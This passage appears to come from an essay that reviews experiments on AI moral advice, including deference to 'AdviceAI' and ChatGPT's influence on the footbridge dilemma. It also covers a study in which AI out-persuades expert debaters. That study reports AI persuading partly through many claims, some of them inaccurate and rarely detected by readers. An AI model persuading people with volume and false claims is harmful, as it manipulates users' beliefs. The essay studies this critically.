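Myers and Everett (2025), cited by Landes and colleagues, found that people expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian than human ones and distrust utilitarian advisers. People also rated human advisers as more trustworthy when the advice was identical. But distrust doesn't seem to reduce the influence of advice much. Utilitarian advice had little effect in Wolff's nine sacrificial dilemmas but a large effect in the American footbridge experiment.

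In everyday life, people may not know that a machine wrote the advice. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), from Google DeepMind, participants tried to tell whether people or language models had written justifications for various choices. They did better than chance but were right less than 75% of the time.

Landes's second study tested whether people pay attention to an adviser's record. The 490 participants talked to "AdviceAI", which was GPT-4o instructed to be either useful or useless. When one participant asked the useless version about teammates who weren't doing their share, it recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. After two such exchanges, participants rated the useless version at −33 and the useful one at 38, on a scale from −50 to 50.

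Both versions then appeared to give the same sensible advice about selling the laptop or a used car. Participants had already judged the case once, so the researchers could measure how far their answers moved. Selfish and generous advice pushed answers about 24 points apart when it came from the useful version and about 29 points apart when it came from the useless one. This difference could easily be due to chance, but the margin of error makes it unlikely that a bad record reduced the advice's influence by more than about a fifth.

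One explanation is that participants thought AdviceAI had improved. After the sensible advice, they raised their rating of the useless version from −33 to about 1. But they still rated it well below the useful version, so someone deferring selectively should have given its advice less weight. The result is less worrying if participants ignored AdviceAI's record because they were judging the arguments for themselves.

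### Do the reasons matter?

The third study tested this possibility. All 663 participants used the helpful AdviceAI, which then recommended the selfish option. One group read the reasons from the earlier studies. Another read the recommendation followed only by a neutral restatement of the dilemma. A third read absurd reasons, such as the claim that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold for only $200.

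The bare recommendation moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option. Good reasons moved them about 10 points, a figure calculated from the published averages. The difference between the two was not statistically significant, so Landes and colleagues conclude that good reasons added nothing detectable. Absurd reasons moved people about 7 points in the opposite direction, but the researchers had not predicted this and advise caution about it.

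The third study's reported statistics are compatible with good reasons adding anything from nothing to about 7 points, and 7 points would double the effect of the recommendation. The study therefore doesn't show that good reasons are useless.

A larger experiment makes a big benefit from reasons less likely, at least in one famous case. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, analysed 1,269 people's judgments of the footbridge case. They ran the experiment in May 2023 and registered their plan in advance. *AI and Ethics* published it in 2026 as *Justification optional*. Participants read advice for or against pushing the man, with or without a short argument, from ChatGPT or a "moral advisor". The table shows how many then thought that pushing him was right:

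| Source and form of advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral advisor, with argument | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| Moral advisor, without argument | 78% | 19% | 59 points |
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| ChatGPT, without argument | 77% | 23% | 54 points |

The differences are slightly, but not significantly, smaller in the rows with arguments. If the arguments were persuading people, the differences should be larger there. The arguments were only a few sentences long and came from the 2022 version of ChatGPT, so better ones might have had more effect.

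Participants noticed the arguments and rated advice that included one as more plausible. Among those who followed the advice, people who thought it came from ChatGPT rated it more plausible than people who thought the same text came from a moral advisor. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people follow the advice first and justify doing so afterwards. Since ChatGPT has little moral authority, they tell themselves that its advice made sense. Another explanation is that people expected less from a chatbot and were pleasantly surprised.

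### Deference, or reasons people supply for themselves

Landes and colleagues infer that people defer to a recommendation as long as it "seems good enough". Krügel and colleagues similarly think that people find moral dilemmas uncomfortable and welcome any advice as an easy way out.

But a bare recommendation can also make people think of reasons. Anyone advised to sell the laptop for $300 can see that the reason is the extra $100, and GPT-4o's four sentences of argument added little to this. The reasoned and unreasoned versions may have worked about equally well because both drew attention to the same obvious considerations. A participant who changed his mind because of those considerations would not have been deferring to the advice.

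This explanation fits the second study better than deference does. AdviceAI's terrible record should have mattered if people were relying on its authority, but not if they were thinking about the $100. Most participants in the third study also denied that the recommendation itself was a reason to change their answer, but the 2022 experiment shows that people are poor judges of what influenced them.

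The absurd reasons don't settle the question, because they could have affected readers in several ways. Readers may have taken them as a warning not to defer, as Landes and colleagues think. Or the absurd reasons may have distracted readers from better ones, or led them to think that no better ones existed.

It is also unclear how much of the 7-point shift, if any, came from the recommendation, because the third study had no group that judged the dilemma twice without advice. Some people may move towards the middle when asked again. The second study avoids this problem by comparing advice in opposite directions, so it gives stronger evidence that advice influences people.

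Researchers could test whether people defer to AdviceAI or think of their own reasons by telling participants, after they have answered, that a coin toss decided which option it recommended. People who had deferred would lose their reason for the new answer and should tend to return to their old one, while people who had thought of their own reasons should mostly keep the new answer. Until someone runs a test like this, we know that recommendations influence people but not whether deference is the cause.

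The uncle has reason to worry under either explanation. Models sometimes reverse their recommendation when a user gives the same considerations in a different order. If the seller tends to move towards whatever his chatbot recommends, the order of his sentences could therefore determine who gets the laptop.

### Why persuasive machines make conviction weaker evidence

The advice in these experiments was short. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) studied 18,978 whole conversations with 6,923 people. In most of them, an AI or a human tried to persuade someone to support a policy in the UK. Compared with people who had chatted about something neutral, people who talked to AI moved about 14 points on a 100-point scale towards the position it argued for. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved people about 8 points.

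In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to AI raised the average donation by about 21p, while professional canvassers raised it by about 7p.

AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It replied almost instantly, with an average of 294 words, whereas debaters took about 95 seconds and averaged 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to a human pace and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The limits also cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. This is only a correlation between group averages, but it suggests that false claims can persuade too.

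People were also bad at noticing false claims. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

These results can be reconciled with the finding that reasons add little to a recommendation. Most people don't know many facts about government policy, so a conversation can teach them something, whereas the seller already knows everything in GPT-4o's four sentences. In both kinds of study, though, people responded less to the quality of the support than a defender of weighing would hope.

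Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, takes a more favourable view. He cites a study of voters in which models persuaded mostly through politeness, evidence and facts, and changed people's views only slightly, though the researchers had told the models to argue respectfully. Persuasion of this kind is better than threats or flattery, provided the facts are true.

An adviser's persuasive skill affects what someone can infer from being convinced. Suppose the seller thinks a moral claim is equally likely to be true or false. His friend can convince him of 60% of true claims and 20% of false ones, so if she convinces him, he should raise his probability that the claim is true from 50% to 75%. A chatbot can convince him of 95% of true claims and 80% of false ones, so if it convinces him, he should raise his probability only to 54%, even if he feels more convinced than he did by his friend.

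However, a persuasive chatbot's failure to convince him is more informative than his friend's. If his friend argues for the claim and he remains unconvinced, the probability that it is true should fall to 33%, compared with 20% if the chatbot makes its best case and fails. This is another reason to ask the chatbot for the best case on each side, since one of the two may fail to convince him.

Many people resist persuasion by real AI systems. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% in the human groups. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. But people who consult chatbots about moral questions every week would be influenced again before the previous effect had faded.

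Changing someone's mind isn't bad in itself. Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* describes DeliberationBench, which compares the opinion changes AI produces with those in deliberative polls, where people learn about and discuss an issue before giving their opinion again. Its creators don't think a perfect match is necessarily best, but they would be concerned by a zero or negative correlation. A similar comparison for moral advice would show whether chatbots shift people's views in the same direction as further reflection.

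### Loss of moral skill

There is very little evidence on whether relying on AI makes people worse at moral judgment. Landes and colleagues mention this deskilling as a risk, citing philosophical work and concerns about doctors who use AI, but did not measure it. Wolff discusses the possibility that AI advice erodes moral practice, but didn't test for it in the four studies either. The conversations in *Who's in Charge?* show people handing over moral decisions, but can't show what happened to their abilities afterwards.

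Short experiments are poorly suited to detecting whether reliance on AI advice weakens people's moral judgment, because someone who accepts a single recommendation has barely missed any practice. Even if regular users judged worse than other people, the reason might be that people with less confidence or ability were more likely to ask for advice.

The closest evidence on how AI affects people's skills is about persuasion. Hackenburg's debaters spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They then made about 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness did not improve significantly. This suggests that people can pick up habits from a machine quickly, but it doesn't show whether their moral judgment would get better or worse.

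### What study would settle the matter

Researchers would need to follow users for at least a year. They could randomly assign people to a chatbot that gives verdicts with reasons, a Socratic one that only asks questions, or no AI advice on moral matters. Some people would ignore their assignment, so the researchers should record what everyone used but still compare the groups as assigned.

At the start and end of the year, participants would judge unfamiliar cases without help. The tests should measure whether they notice a moral problem within a long message, change their verdict when a relevant fact changes, and can explain why. If the group that received verdicts fell behind both other groups, that would be good evidence of deskilling. If the Socratic group did best, that would support Lara and Deckers's design.

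A loss of skill could be small, and detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation usually takes about 400 people per group. With three groups, the study would need 1,200 people at the end and perhaps 1,600 at the start to allow for dropouts.

The same study could test selective deference by occasionally giving clearly bad advice on easy cases and explaining afterwards that it was bad. The important measure is how often people follow good advice compared with bad. In the earlier example, a person and a better source disagree in 34 cases out of 100, and the source is right in 27 of them. If she follows it in 80% of all disagreements, her mistakes fall from 30 to 14. If she follows it in 80% of the disagreements where it is right but only 20% of those where it is wrong, they fall to about 10.

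Researchers should also vary how often the chatbot is right on moral questions and tell participants the rate. If people followed a chatbot that is right 60% of the time as readily as one that is right 90% of the time, publishing better reliability figures would do little to protect them. Developers would then have to stop their chatbots from giving verdicts on the kinds of question the chatbots often get wrong.
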